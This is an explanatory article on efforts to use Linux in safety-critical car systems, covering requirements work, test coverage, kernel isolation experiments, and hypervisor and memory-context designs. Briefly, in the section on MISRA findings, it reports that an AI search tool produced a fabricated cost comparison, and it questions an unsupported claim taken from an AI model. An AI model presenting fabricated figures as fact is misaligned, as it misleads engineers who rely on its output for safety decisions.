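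How much this matters depends on the function. Ahmann and Albertella list rear-view cameras, telltales, electronic mirrors and some level 2 driver assistance among existing uses of Linux. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, so if the system shuts down with a clear warning, the driver can take over, though not instantly. Some developers are already working on Linux for level 4, where the car drives itself under set conditions. It doesn't rely on a driver, so a shutdown on a motorway would itself be a hazard.

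Another computer could take over and bring the car to a stop at the roadside. Codethink mentions handing responsibility to another system as one possible response to its watchdog. The backup must have its own sensors, power and software and be ready at any moment.

Ahmann also describes designs that compare the results of several computers. In a "two out of two" design, the same application runs on two different operating systems, two kinds of hardware, or both, and the results must be identical. Railways, where stopping is usually acceptable, use this design up to SIL 4. It detects errors well but makes shutdowns more frequent, since either computer can cause one. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the pair stops about once in 5,000 hours.

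A "two out of three" design can continue when one computer fails. Ahmann's sketch has Linux on two computers with different kinds of processor and Zephyr on a third. This protects against a fault in one machine, but a fault in Linux itself could affect two of the three. If both Linux computers produced the same wrong result, they would outvote Zephyr, and if both crashed, there would be no second result to compare with Zephyr's. The variation in kernel paths that Okech, Mc Guire and Okelo-Odongo observed might make identical failures less likely, but nobody has shown by how much. Using three different operating systems would remove this weakness, but the carmaker would have to make the application run on all three.

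### What is gained if Linux is not trusted

As engineers move more responsibility away from Linux, the safety case becomes easier, but Linux contributes less to the safety function. As Ahmann puts it, "Someone has to do the safety work anyway." In his second and third arrangements, the carmaker has to qualify an RTOS, and perhaps a hypervisor, and maintain them alongside Linux. Linux was appealing partly because it might replace this mixture of systems.

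Ahmann nevertheless concludes that most companies combine Linux with certified components because certifying the whole kernel is too difficult and expensive. The evidence for "most" is thin. He gives no figures, and the same sentence appears in his May 2025 slides with Albertella as an answer from the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a warning that such answers are not always correct. Ahmann knows the industry well and presumably adopted the sentence because it matches his experience.

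The combination is worthwhile when the check is much simpler than the function. Drawing an instrument cluster takes millions of lines of graphics code, but comparing a few symbols with stored images takes very little code. The carmaker keeps the drivers, tools and programmers that come with Linux and has to qualify only a small checker. For pedestrian detection, the monitor could become nearly as complex as the detector, so the combination would save little work.

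So the method works best for functions with easily checked results and a safe state that the car can reach quickly. Carmakers that want Linux to do more have to give it safety requirements of its own, and these will apply to kernel code whose developers never wrote down what it was supposed to guarantee.

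## Requirements and tests for a kernel written without them

A requirement is a statement of what software must do. The code has a fault wherever its behavior differs from the requirement, so a tester who has only a description of what the code does cannot find the fault.

For example, one function in the kernel's tracing subsystem, which records what the kernel is doing as it runs, switches the recording of an event on or off by calling another function. Until 2025, if switching off failed, it did not report the error to its caller. A tester who worked from the code would have forced a failure, expected no error, and recorded a pass. Paoloni, an engineer at Red Hat, later wrote down that the function returns 0 on success and otherwise any error from the function it called (Paoloni, 2025). The old code fails a test based on that description.

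Chuck Wolber, who works on airborne software at Boeing, wrote in the discussion of Paoloni's *[RFC v2 PATCH 2/3] /dev/mem* that every kernel test is at present an educated guess at the intended design. He distinguished verifying code (it does the thing right) from validating it (it does the right thing). Good tests can take over much of the verification, but people still have to do the validation.

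### Candidates for a specification

The provisions for existing software, including ISO/PAS 8926, let an integrator write the requirements after the code. Someone still has to find out what the kernel should do, and there are four obvious places to look.

POSIX is the most formal. Its 2008 version defines 1,177 functions, according to The Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel*, and Linux is highly compatible with it, with some known exceptions. But many POSIX functions belong to the C library. Of the 821 that Android implements, only 343 relate to kernel calls. POSIX also contains little on drivers.

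The manual pages describe Linux itself, follow a consistent structure, and are supposed to be up to date. They mostly cover what a call does and which errors it returns, and Pierce found little in them about overload.

Comments in the source are closest to the code, but they can be wrong. When Paoloni documented the driver for /dev/mem, a file that gives programs direct access to the machine's physical memory, he found a comment about a return value of 0 for negative addresses. He could not see how the code would ever produce that value, and nothing in the source showed whether the comment or the code was wrong. He also asked whether the driver's read function should return a particular error when the address is too high, as its write function does, but the source did not settle that either.

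Many open-source developers regard the code itself as the specification. The code could then never contain a bug, because whatever it did would be correct by definition. Derek Jones objects on The Shape of Code that source code specifies what a program does, not what it is supposed to do.

### Red Hat's manual pages and an estimate of 24,000 tests

According to Jones, Red Hat treated the manual pages as the specification for its In-Vehicle Operating System, extracted requirements from them and wrote tests for those requirements. The system is certified for use up to ASIL B. In May 2025, the company apparently still planned to link the requirements to the code. Jones, who has worked on the requirements in the C standard and in Microsoft's server protocols, had never seen manual pages used this way before. He thought that someone who knew the kernel could probably get meaningful requirements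 out of them.

He then estimated how many tests this would take:

1. His own computer had 587 header files that declare what programs can request from the kernel. Most of them contain only constants and data layouts, so he put the number of functions in the low thousands and assumed 2,000.
2. Many functions have options that change what they do, and the headers usually define a named constant, or macro, for each. From a count he had made about 20 years earlier, he guessed 10,000.
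3. Each function and each option needs a test of correct use and a test of incorrect use. That makes (2,000 + 10,000) × 2 = 24,000 test files.

Jones calls this analysis hand-wavy. It omits the contents of data structures and combinations of options, and he thinks the combinations would multiply the number of actual tests at least tenfold. On the other hand, a carmaker would compile out much of the optional functionality. For comparison, the validation suite for C compilers had about 1,000 tests in 1990, and he thought 24,000 was low for a large operating system.

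The estimate also covers only the interface between programs and the kernel. All 24,000 tests could pass on a kernel that sometimes runs the braking program 50 milliseconds late. But a single safety function could need far fewer tests. The program that checks a telltale reads some memory, compares it and sends a signal, which might use a few dozen of the 2,000 functions.

### Requirements for individual functions

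ELISA has also tried to write requirements at a lower level, for functions inside the kernel. The work began in 2024 with a session at the Linux Plumbers Conference, an annual meeting of kernel developers. *Defining and maintaining requirements in the Linux Kernel*, by Paoloni, Stewart and Wolber, reports that the maintainers there agreed such requirements were important. They wanted the meaning of each requirement written next to the code, in a format compatible with the existing documentation, and its other formal details kept in separate files. They also wanted tools to check new code against the requirements.

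ELISA's first template gave every requirement a permanent identifier and a hash. According to ELISA Project's *Introducing SW Requirements in the Linux kernel development process* (2025), the hash is a short string computed from the project's name, the file's path, the requirement and the code it applies to. If anyone changes the code or the requirement, the hash no longer matches, and someone has to check whether the two still agree.

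Steven Rostedt, who maintains the tracing subsystem, liked the idea but advised the group to show its value before refining the syntax. The group therefore tried the idea on his code first, with three results.

The first was the bug in the function that ignored errors. Paoloni changed the function to pass the error on and raise a warning, and the stable maintainers picked up the fix for version 6.6 as well.

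The second was a redundant flag that recorded whether anyone was using an event in a certain mode. Since 2013 the kernel had also kept a count of those users, which gave the same information. Rostedt (2025), in *[for-next][PATCH 6/8] tracing*, removed the flag.

The third result began as a mistake. Paoloni (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 0/2] tracing*, proposed fixes to the functions that let users switch events on and off. He and his colleagues now cite the proposal as an example of how easily one can mistake a feature for a bug. In response, they added "assumptions of use" (here, conditions that the calling code must meet) to the template. If the caller ignores these conditions, one of the functions can report the wrong status for an event.

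The group's next subject was the /dev/mem driver, in the file drivers/char/mem.c. For the function that copies physical memory to a program, read_mem(), the proposed requirements amounted to the following:

1. The function shall check whether the starting address is higher than the machine allows.
2. It shall check that the requested range exists and that the kernel can reach it.
3. For each page (a fixed-size block of memory) in the range, it shall check whether the program may read it. It shall copy the contents of permitted pages and substitute zeros for restricted ones.
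4. It shall advance the position in the file by the number of bytes copied, including the zeros.

A list of possible return values and errors came next. The wording follows a guideline by Paoloni, Wolber and Stewart in *How-to write testable code specifications*. Each sentence has a subject, the verb "shall", an action and an object, with a condition or constraint if necessary. The guideline rules out "shall not", because a test cannot show that something never happens.

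### The maintainers' objections

Paoloni, in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] Add testable code specifications*, sent these requirements, the guideline and some tests to the kernel mailing list in September 2025. The patches added 2,146 lines.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied that Paoloni seemed to be "repeating the code of the function in a different language". He asked why people would trust the specification if they were not convinced that the code was correct, and who or what would use the text.

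Paoloni answered that without a specification, reviewers have only their own judgement, and testers take their expectations from the code, including its errors. If the specification is wrong, testing or review will show that it disagrees with the code, and people will then examine both. Wolber conceded that the kernel's design had emerged without requirements, so the group could only work backwards. Ideally, the original developer would confirm the result. Otherwise, the group would assert a specification and bring the code, the text and the tests into agreement over time.

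Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels and helps maintain this driver, had more practical objections. He called the effort "folly" and asked which functions needed such documentation, how many there were, and who would maintain it for the next 40 years. He wrote that when certification bodies demanded similar documents in the past, the company selling the product produced a thick book outside the kernel, which then sat on a shelf and went out of date. He also recalled a campaign to put a machine-readable licence tag in every source file, a far simpler task that remains unfinished because the people who asked for it did not do the work.

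The group gave inconsistent reasons for the work. Paoloni's first reason was that requirements would help justify using Linux in cars and aircraft. But when Kroah-Hartman asked how many functions the regulators needed, Wolber replied "Exactly zero", explaining that the work was meant to relieve overburdened maintainers. Kroah-Hartman concluded that a formal style was therefore unnecessary and invited the group to send ordinary documentation patches.

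A list of functions needed for one particular car would have been a better starting point for the pilot, and ELISA's system analysis is supposed to lead to such lists. Instead, according to the ELISA Project (2025), the pilot was part of an effort to test old, fundamental parts of the kernel that few developers dare to touch. /dev/mem is old, but it is also optional, and a carmaker would probably leave it out of a safety-related kernel.

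In February 2026, Paoloni, in *[RFC PATCH v3 0/6] some /dev/mem specifications and traced testing*, tried again with a simpler version. He dropped the guideline and the word "shall" and listed each function's behaviours under plain numbers. Alessandro Carminati wrote 1,323 lines of accompanying tests, and each test listed the behaviours it checked. Kroah-Hartman rejected the numbering. He wrote that without an automatic link between a comment in one file and a test in another, the two would certainly fall out of sync, as even lists within a single file had done for more than 20 years. Paoloni offered to write the automatic checks or drop the numbers.

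The patches contained two such slips. One heading misspelled the function name memory_lseek as "memory_leeek", and another used "expectations" where the format required "behavior". A short program could have caught both, so they support Kroah-Hartman's warning and Paoloni's remedy about equally.

### A separate repository

After this second rejection, the group decided to keep the requirements outside the kernel. Paoloni, Wolber and Stewart presented the plan at the London workshop in June (*Defining Linux Kernel Requirements and Test Specifications out of the Kernel Tree*, 2026). A separate repository will hold requirements and test specifications and link them to the kernel source without requiring changes to it.

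The links will use SPDX, a standard format for listing the components of a piece of software with their origins and licences. Version 3.1, still in development at the time of the workshop, adds a safety profile with records like these:

| Record | What it contains | What it links to |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An identifier, the statement, a hash and, optionally, a reason | The code that implements it and the specification for verifying it |
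| Test specification | The method (such as a test, analysis or inspection) and the conditions before and after | Test cases and evidence, such as logs |
| Evaluation result | Pass, fail or inconclusive, with a reason | The test specification |
| Assumption | A condition of use and, optionally, a reason | Other assumptions it depends on |

The profile keeps the evaluation separate from the test's raw output because a log alone does not show that the kernel met a requirement. If the linked code changes, the requirement may stay the same, but someone has to confirm that it still applies.

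BASIL, an ELISA tool developed at Red Hat, is meant to support this model. *ELISA Tools Working Group*, by Pellecchia, Carminati and Gurvitz, describes how BASIL links requirements, test specifications, test cases and justifications to sections of code in a traceability matrix. It can also run tests and attach the results, and it tries to repair links automatically when code moves.

The separate repository spares the maintainers work they did not want, but it comes close to the thick book that Kroah-Hartman described. Maintainers asked in 2024 for requirements to be kept beside the code, but they will no longer see them there when they review a patch. The hash can show that something has changed, but a person still has to judge whether the change matters. This may be manageable for a carmaker that stays on one long-term version, because only changes to the linked functions need attention.

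Losing the maintainers' confirmation would be more serious. ELISA Project's *Linux Kernel Requirements* (2025) included among its three principles that every requirement should be traced to the developer's intent, for example through the maintainer's signature on the patch that adds it. Requirements in ELISA's own repository have no such signature, though the group plans to review them with any interested maintainers. The group has also begun to adopt kernel developer Sasha Levin's framework for formally specifying kernel interfaces, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Defining and maintaining requirements in the Linux Kernel* (2025).

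### How much of the kernel tests reach

Structural coverage is the share of the code that runs during testing. ISO 26262 highly recommends statement coverage (every statement runs) for ASIL A and B, and branch coverage (every decision goes each way at least once) from ASIL B upwards. For ASIL D it adds modified condition/decision coverage. The standard sets no percentage, but developers have to add tests for any unreached code or justify the gap.

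The tests should be based on the requirements, so measuring code coverage also helps check the requirements. Paoloni and colleagues explain that if a full set of tests does not run some of the code, a requirement may be missing, the code may do something nobody intended, or the tests may be inadequate.

Most kernel testing does not start from requirements. Colin King maintains stress-ng, a tool that puts heavy or unusual loads on the scheduler, memory, file systems and network. He measures which lines of kernel code his tests reach and adds tests for the rest. Error-handling code is hard to reach because errors are rare, so he makes memory requests fail on purpose. He has found bugs this way. The ELISA Project reports that his coverage is rising but that he can't keep up with the kernel's growth.

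Drivers are the largest gap. A test suite that reached every line outside them would cover only a sixth of the kernel. There are thousands of drivers, and most need a particular piece of hardware to run. Even reading from certain devices can have side effects, so Carminati made some of his /dev/mem tests optional. King plans to focus on code that many drivers share, and he has asked ELISA's members to name the drivers that matter most and to provide the hardware to test them.

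An integrator can ignore most of this gap, since a car needs only the drivers for its own chips. Only coverage of that configuration matters, though the last few percent may take most of the effort. Jones expects almost anyone to reach 95% coverage and then face dead code and conditions that are very hard to reproduce.

High coverage from a stress test is also weaker evidence than the same coverage from requirements-based tests. The function that ignored errors could have run millions of times under stress without crashing. Only a test that compared its return value with the correct value would have exposed the fault.

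### Millions of coding-rule findings

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, produces millions of MISRA C findings for the kernel. Each finding needs a correction or a reason to accept it. Many are matters of style. For example, MISRA C discourages the "goto" statement, which kernel programmers routinely use to clean up after an error.

In NVIDIA's trial of AI for this job, Eli Gurvitz sorts the findings into acceptable deviations, potential issues and unknowns. Engineers rank the potential issues and test whether they are real bugs. They can write one general permit for findings that recur. The ELISA Project says the method has uncovered a real vulnerability. Gurvitz also showed that a finding that is harmless in one Linux version can need reassessment when the surrounding code changes.

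ELISA's Tools group plans to turn this into a shared tool, Tigran, which will sort findings into only two classes. A finding is a deviation if there is proof that it cannot cause a failure in a particular configuration, and a potential issue otherwise. Pellecchia and colleagues expect carmakers to use Tigran's deviations directly in a safety case.

At the end of his talk in London, Gurvitz raised the question of how far the sorting can be trusted, which remains open. His slides contained a small example of the problem, a cost comparison from an AI search tool that turned out to be fabricated. Olivier Charrier of Wind River advised the workshop to use AI with a person in the loop and to claim no safety credit for its output until the standards are updated. Nicola Di Miscio of NVIDIA recommended tuning AI reviewers to miss as little as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

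Checking a sample by hand would help, but it would take a lot of time. Suppose the tool accepts two million findings as harmless. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 were wrongly accepted, engineers would have to examine about 30,000 chosen at random and find no mistakes. At ten minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours, and up to 200 wrongly accepted findings could still remain.

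This could change, depending on what "proof" means in Tigran's definition. If the tool produces an argument that a separate program can check, an assessor needs to trust only the checker. If it produces a plausible explanation in English, someone has to read it.

### Whether the requirements merely restate the code

Corbet's objection is partly right about /dev/mem. The first requirement for read_mem() is to check the address, which is a step in the code. The requirement does not itself specify what should happen if the check fails, although Paoloni had asked that about the read function a few weeks earlier. One of the later tests requests zero bytes and accepts either 0 or an error, because no requirement specifies which is correct.

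The tracing trial went better because Paoloni checked the code against an outside expectation, that a function should report its failures. Where he had no such knowledge, he mistook a feature for a bug. So a requirement written after the code is useful as evidence of correctness only if it draws on an independent source, such as the original developer, a manual page that users rely on, or the needs of the car. Charrier suggested that AI could derive requirements from existing source code. This would take much less work, but the requirements would still need an independent source because they would tend to reproduce the code's faults.

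Even a plain restatement has some value because it records how one version behaves, so a test can detect when an update changes that behaviour. Other programmers can also learn from it what they may rely on. According to Wolber, one maintainer was delighted because he used to have to relearn a piece of code every time he worked on it.

A safety case would still have to link these requirements to a hazard. ISO 26262 derives requirements from a safety goal, while ELISA's requirements start from individual functions. For the telltale, engineers would have to break down "confirmations must stop when the checks stop" into requirements on the scheduler, the timers and the watchdog driver. The trial covered only one tracing file and one optional driver, which is too little to show how much work that would be.

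The ban on "shall not" is also difficult to follow because many safety requirements are negative. Engineers can rephrase some of them. For example, "the safety manager must not confirm a wrong picture" can become "if the comparison fails, the safety manager shall return an error and send no confirmation", which a tester can check. But "no other code may overwrite the stored result of the comparison" applies to every driver in the kernel, and testing the safety manager's own functions can't show that every driver complies.

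## Keeping other code from disturbing the safety function

A safety function can be free of faults and still fail because other code on the same computer disturbs it. ISO 26262 therefore requires freedom from interference between software elements with different ratings. The standard groups interference by the way a failure spreads:

- Memory: one element overwrites data that belongs to another.
- Timing and execution: one element keeps another from running when it should, for example by occupying the processor.
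- Exchange of information: a message between two elements gets lost, altered, delayed or repeated, or comes from the wrong sender.

In the telltale example, a sound driver could change the stored result of the picture check, a video player could use so much processor time that the check runs late, or the checking program could receive an old picture and treat it as new.

Security engineers also isolate programs from each other, but they mainly protect the kernel from hostile programs. For functional safety, the kernel is the main danger. NVIDIA (2025) told the Automotive Linux Summit that "we need to protect the system from Linux", which it called the opposite of security. Secrecy also matters less for safety, because an audio driver can read the braking program's memory without endangering anyone, as long as it cannot write there.

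Freedom from interference also differs from reliability. Frequent crashes that blank the telltale screen are only a nuisance, but a kernel that silently changes one result after running for ten years may violate the safety goal. Stoppa (2025), in *Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux while minimizing expectations from upstream kernel*, explains in lay terms that support for safety features must not stop silently for longer than a given time. That time depends on the physical situation. In NVIDIA's example, a car at 100 km/h travels one metre in 36 milliseconds.

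### What a faulty driver can reach

The processor's memory management unit (MMU) translates the addresses that programs use into locations in physical memory. It works in pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, and blocks any access that a page's permissions do not allow. This confines each application to its own address space.

The MMU does little to restrict the kernel, because the kernel sets the permissions and has a linear mapping, a range of addresses that covers all physical memory. According to NVIDIA, kernel code can write to anything in the kernel's address space that is not write-protected there, including the kernel's own data, the memory of every process, and the control registers of devices. A stray write could therefore corrupt the scheduler's data or change the interrupt controller's settings so that a signal from a sensor never arrives.

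Many devices can also write to memory without going through the processor's MMU. A separate unit can restrict them, but only if it is configured correctly. According to the ELISA Project, Eclipse S-CORE assumes that the platform it runs on protects against such writes.

NVIDIA estimated the cost of qualifying all the kernel code in a product instead of isolating it. Version 6.5 of the kernel had about 36.8 million lines. If a product uses 5% of them and an engineer can qualify 1,500 lines a year, the work would take 1,226 engineers one year and cost about $300 million. The figures are rough, and NVIDIA used them to promote its own design. But even at a tenth of that cost, repeating the work for each new kernel version would be hard to afford.

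### Three experiments with Linux memory

Alessandro Carminati of NVIDIA, who leads ELISA's group on Linux features, has built experiments that show some of these problems. He presented them at the London workshop in *A PoC Based Framework to Evaluate Linux VMA Criticalities in Safety-Critical Systems* (Carminati, 2026).

In the main experiment, described in *When “Probably Safe” Is Not Safe Enough*, Carminati examined where the kernel places its data. He wrote a tool that shows how each page of physical memory is used. On an ordinary x86 computer, kernel pages and application pages lay next to each other. ELISA's reference platform, a virtual machine with an ARM64 processor, at first seemed to separate them much better, partly because large pages hid the details and partly because the machine was idle. He switched off the large pages and deliberately fragmented the memory by allocating many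 kernel objects and freeing most of them. Kernel and application pages then appeared side by side there too.

He also checked how close the data came to the boundary. In one case, a 512-byte kernel object ended exactly at the end of its page, and the next page belonged to an application. A bug that made the kernel write one byte past the end of the object would have changed the application's data.

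To show the effect, Carminati wrote a small program that waits, prints a message and exits. While it waited, a kernel module overwrote the message through the linear mapping. The program then printed "corrupt" and exited normally, and the kernel reported no error. This worked even when the message was in read-only memory, because the read-only restriction applies only to the program's own addresses, and the linear mapping has separate permissions for the same physical page.

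The module looked up its target deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often a real bug would do this. Carminati does not claim that it is likely. He lists five known kernel flaws, from Dirty COW in 2016 to three found in 2026, as evidence that bugs do break the kernel's rules about memory ownership. These are known mainly as security flaws, and a bug that an attacker can trigger may hardly ever be triggered by accident in a car.

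The second experiment concerns timing. When a program requests memory, Linux usually grants the request at once but assigns physical pages only when the program first uses them. The first access may therefore delay the program long after it started, which is a problem if that access is in code that runs only in an emergency. Developers of real-time programs avoid the delay by using all the memory once at start-up and locking it in RAM. Carminati gives no figures for the delay.

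In the third experiment, several processes together requested more memory than the computer had. Under the usual policy, they all started and failed only when they began to use the memory, whereas under a stricter policy the same workload may not start. The stricter policy is safer because the failure comes before the car moves, but much Linux software depends on the usual one. For example, a large process that copies itself may need twice its memory under the stricter policy, even if the copy uses hardly any.

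When Linux runs out of memory, it kills a process to free some. That process could be the safety program unless the integrator has configured the system to prevent this. An entertainment program that uses too much memory can trigger the problem, even without a kernel bug.

Carminati wants to turn such experiments into measures of isolation and predictable timing. According to the ELISA Project, the framework does not yet produce risk figures.

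### What the kernel's own features can do

An integrator can reduce interference considerably with features that Linux already has:

1. Run the safety function as a separate process, so that the MMU protects its memory from other applications.
2. Put the other programs into control groups, which limit how much memory and processor time they can use.
3. Reserve a processor core for the safety function and move other programs and most interrupts to the remaining cores.
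4. Give the function a high real-time priority, or use the scheduler SCHED_DEADLINE to reserve, say, 3 milliseconds of processor time in every 10.
5. Build the kernel with PREEMPT_RT, an option that shortens the longest delays.

In an ordinary kernel, an urgent program may have to wait while the kernel finishes less urgent work. PREEMPT_RT lets the scheduler interrupt most of this work. Most interrupt handlers run as threads with their own priorities, and most threads that wait for a lock sleep instead of occupying the processor. If an urgent thread needs a lock that a less urgent one holds, the holder temporarily gets the higher priority so that it can release the lock sooner.

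PREEMPT_RT was a separate patch for about twenty years before Torvalds merged it into Linux 6.12 in 2024. In *Towards a RISC-V Open Platform for Next-generation Automotive ECUs*, Cuomo, Scordino and colleagues (2023) used the patch to make Linux more responsive but still ran the safety-critical functions under a small real-time system on a separate processor.

These features mostly protect programs from each other. Some interference between programs remains, because a reserved core usually shares its connection to memory, and often part of its cache, with the other cores. A more serious limitation is that the kernel enforces all the restrictions. A control group's limits, for example, are kernel data, so a stray write by a driver can change them.

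An integrator who relies on these features must therefore trust the whole kernel. The certificate for Red Hat's In-Vehicle Operating System covers ASIL B and QM applications on one kernel. Red Hat qualifies the kernel code that ASIL B applications use. It removes unnecessary code and analyses the rest to verify that it does not interfere. It also uses run-time checks that detect some kinds of memory corruption, but these may not detect a write like the one in Carminati's experiment, where the kernel stored a value through a valid pointer.

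Stoppa objects that relying on development processes for freedom from interference is like assuming that whole classes of bugs are absent. NVIDIA is offering a different solution, and Red Hat's analysis of the remaining code goes further than Stoppa's description suggests. But the analysis has to cover a lot of code, and a mistake in the analysis leaves the safety function unprotected. ELISA's *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System* starts from the more cautious assumption that the kernel is QM or that engineers can raise it to QM with reviews and tests.

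The main attraction is lower cost, since the carmaker doesn't need a hypervisor or a second operating system, and applications can use Linux in the normal way. The drawbacks are that a reserved core may be idle much of the time, PREEMPT_RT usually reduces throughput, and someone has to analyse the kernel again when it changes.

### Why nobody can calculate the longest delay

On a simple controller, engineers can calculate a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to run. They find the longest path through the code, limit the number of times each loop can run, and add up the time each instruction takes.

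This does not work for Linux on a modern car computer, partly because of the caches and automatic slowdowns that OSADL has to deal with. Reading a value may take a few processor cycles if it is in the cache and hundreds if it isn't. In the kernel, the path the code takes depends on interrupts, locks held by other threads and the state of many data structures. Assuming the worst for all of these at once would give a time far too long to be useful.

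OSADL uses its test computers to measure delays under PREEMPT_RT. ELISA's *From Safety Processes to Latency Monitoring* (2026) reports about 200 of these computers, some idle and others under heavy processor or graphics load. The main tool, cyclictest, runs a thread that sleeps until a set time and records how late the kernel wakes it. OSADL also records the hardware, kernel version, configuration and patches. Engineers can use the timestamp of an unusually long delay to look for its cause in the other data.

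The number of measurements can give a false impression of certainty. A thread that wakes every millisecond produces about 31.5 billion measurements a year. If none exceeds a chosen limit, the statistical rule used for failure-free operation supports a claim, with 95% confidence, of less than one excessive delay in about 2,900 hours. Supporting a claim of less than one in 100,000 hours, the minimum for SIL 1, would take 35 identical computers running for a year. The monitored systems differ in hardware, software and load, so OSADL can't simply add up their hours.

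Cyclictest measures how late a program starts, so the integrator must separately measure how long the safety function takes to run. The measurements are most useful for comparing kernel versions and setting deadlines. If the longest delay measured in a year is 0.2 milliseconds and the function can tolerate 20 milliseconds, the integrator has a large margin, and a watchdog can handle the rare delay that exceeds that limit.

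### A supervisor below the kernel

Arrighetti and Armbruster (2025) write in *Making it possible to build safe and secure systems with Linux* that the car software company Elektrobit and the Linux specialist emlix believe Linux is dependable but cannot demonstrate that it is. In EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, the companies therefore leave the kernel unqualified and add a supervisor that detects when it misbehaves.

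The design uses the privilege levels of Arm processors. Applications run at level 0, the Linux kernel at level 1, and Elektrobit's hypervisor at level 2. In a virtual machine, every memory address goes through two translations. The kernel controls the first and the hypervisor controls the second, so the hypervisor can block an access that the kernel has allowed.

Normally, a hypervisor applies the same second translation to everything in a virtual machine. Elektrobit's hypervisor has different versions for the kernel and for the safety applications. A safety application can write to its own memory, while the kernel can only read it. If the kernel tries to write there, the following happens:

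1. The processor stops the write and passes control to the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor calls the supervisor.
3. The supervisor checks whether the write is legitimate. The kernel might, for example, be delivering data that the application requested.
4. If the write is legitimate, the supervisor carries it out itself. Otherwise, it blocks the write and reports a violation.

The supervisor also checks that the application's memory is loaded correctly at the start. When the kernel switches back to the application, the supervisor checks that the processor's registers have the right contents. The hypervisor checks that the application is running.

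This design would have blocked the write to the program's text in Carminati's experiment. Schlosser's *Enhancing automotive HPC safety with Linux* describes a similar demonstration in which Elektrobit makes the kernel access a forbidden memory area. The supervisor detects the access and signals it to a separate computer.

An integrator using this design must trust the processor, the hypervisor, the supervisor and the safety application. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *A Linux based OS solution for safety related applications* (2024), the libraries that the application uses must also meet the safety standards. The kernel doesn't have to meet them, so Elektrobit can update it separately.

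Arrighetti and Armbruster state that the product does not ensure that the kernel works correctly or supplies correct data. It also does not deal with hardware faults, and it leaves the reaction to a violation to the carmaker. If a faulty camera driver delivers an old picture, for example, the supervisor may accept the delivery as legitimate.

The application therefore has to check its own inputs. The sender commonly adds a counter, a checksum and an identifier to each message, so that the receiver can detect missing, repeated, altered or misdirected messages even when the fault occurred in the kernel. These checks cannot detect data that was already wrong when the sender added them.

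The protection also requires the applications to avoid certain system calls (requests to the kernel) that would let the kernel work on their memory without supervision, according to Eclipse S-CORE's *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications (EBcLfSA)*. The publicly available version is only for development, but it warns programmers when they use these calls.

The hypervisor has to support several unusual features, including the duplicate translations, so a carmaker cannot easily substitute an ordinary one. Javaid (2025), who works at Elektrobit, lists these requirements in *Hypervisors are scary, So why use them for enabling Linux for Safety*. He responds to the concern that hypervisors are slow by pointing to hardware support, but he gives no measurements.

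Flaherty's *Functional safety assessment for open source automotive Linux* reports that the certification company TÜV Nord gave the product a positive technical assessment as a safety element out of context for ASIL B and SIL 2. This is less than a certificate, but a company statement in Automotive World, *Elektrobit continues acceleration toward safe and secure software-defined mobility*, says that the assessment cleared the way towards full certification. The statement also announces an ASIL B certificate from TÜV Süd, which covers only the base of the hypervisor. Elektrobit's product page, *EB corbos Linux for automotive*, cites a "feasibility report" from TÜV Nord to support its ASIL B claim.

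Carmakers are nevertheless getting closer to using it. Elektrobit (2026) said in March that it had brought Linux-based functional safety to a "production-grade automotive platform" with Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems.

For functions above ASIL B, Schlosser suggests decomposition, in which two redundant ASIL B elements together meet an ASIL D requirement. The elements must be sufficiently independent. If both run under the same hypervisor, a fault in it could affect both at once, so the hypervisor would need evidence at ASIL D.

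### Memory contexts inside the kernel

NVIDIA wants to protect parts of the kernel as well as applications. A driver for a brake sensor, for example, may need to keep its data safe from the rest of the kernel. *NVIDIA Linux For Safety* (Stoppa, 2026) describes a design that creates protected areas, or "safe havens", inside an otherwise unqualified kernel. Stoppa presents it as a technology demonstration and does not promise a product.

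The design gives the kernel several memory maps, called contexts. They all map the same addresses to the same physical pages, but with different permissions. Code in any context can read everything, but can write only to data in its own context or a lower one. The ordinary kernel runs in the lowest context, so it cannot alter protected data. Each processor core can use a different context, and the scheduler switches contexts when it switches threads.

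Restricting threads is not enough, because a protected thread calls many ordinary kernel functions. If these ran with the thread's full rights, engineers would have to qualify them too. NVIDIA therefore uses a compiler plugin that inserts context switches into selected functions. Stoppa's example is printk, the kernel function that writes log messages:

1. A driver in a high context calls printk.
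2. The inserted code saves the driver's context and switches to the lowest one.
3. Printk writes the message. If it has a bug, the MMU stops it from changing the driver's protected data.
4. The inserted code restores the driver's context, and the driver continues.

Code can therefore change protected data only if it runs in a thread with sufficient rights and uses a function that engineers have selected for this purpose. Those functions still have to be qualified.

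The kernel's memory managers could give a protected thread memory that ordinary code can change or that another thread is already using. Stoppa considers these managers too complex to qualify, so his design checks their results. At start-up, the kernel divides memory into separate pools, one for each context. When a protected thread requests memory, a small qualified monitor checks that the address belongs to the correct pool, that the page isn't already in use according to a duplicated record, and that the virtual address is free. Protected processes get their memory from the same pools, so ordinary kernel code can't alter that memory either.

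The MMU does not prevent delays. NVIDIA lists separate watchdogs for processes, threads and interrupts, which are part of Stoppa's chain of monitors and ultimately depend on the hardware watchdog. Stoppa warns that the thread that signals the watchdog may keep running while the safety process gets no processor time, or that a designer may forget to include an important value in the checks. The kernel can still overwrite the monitor's data even if the monitor is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. This also applies to SafetyGuard, which its developers are writing in Rust.

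The integrator must trust the processor, the context-switching code, the compiler plugin, the allocation monitor and the selected functions. The design also depends on a hypervisor to protect some of the processor's control registers, because the kernel might be able to switch off the protection if it could change them freely.

Engineers can test much of this directly by making ordinary code attempt a forbidden write and checking that the MMU stops it, but they cannot find every omission this way. If they forget to mark a piece of data as safety-relevant, it stays in ordinary memory and the MMU lets ordinary code write to it. If they fail to select a function for a context switch, it runs with its caller's rights, and the mistake has no visible effect until that function has a bug.

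The TÜV Süd report that NVIDIA quoted in December 2025 concerns this kind of gap. The assessors found the approach suitable in principle for ASIL B, but NVIDIA had not yet done a key analysis to support the claim that its monitors were complete, or shown that the safety measures work.

The separate pools increase memory use, and the context switches increase processor time. NVIDIA can reduce the number of switches, but it then has to analyse and qualify more code. Stoppa asks readers not to infer performance figures from his slides. The system needs an Armv8.2 or later processor.

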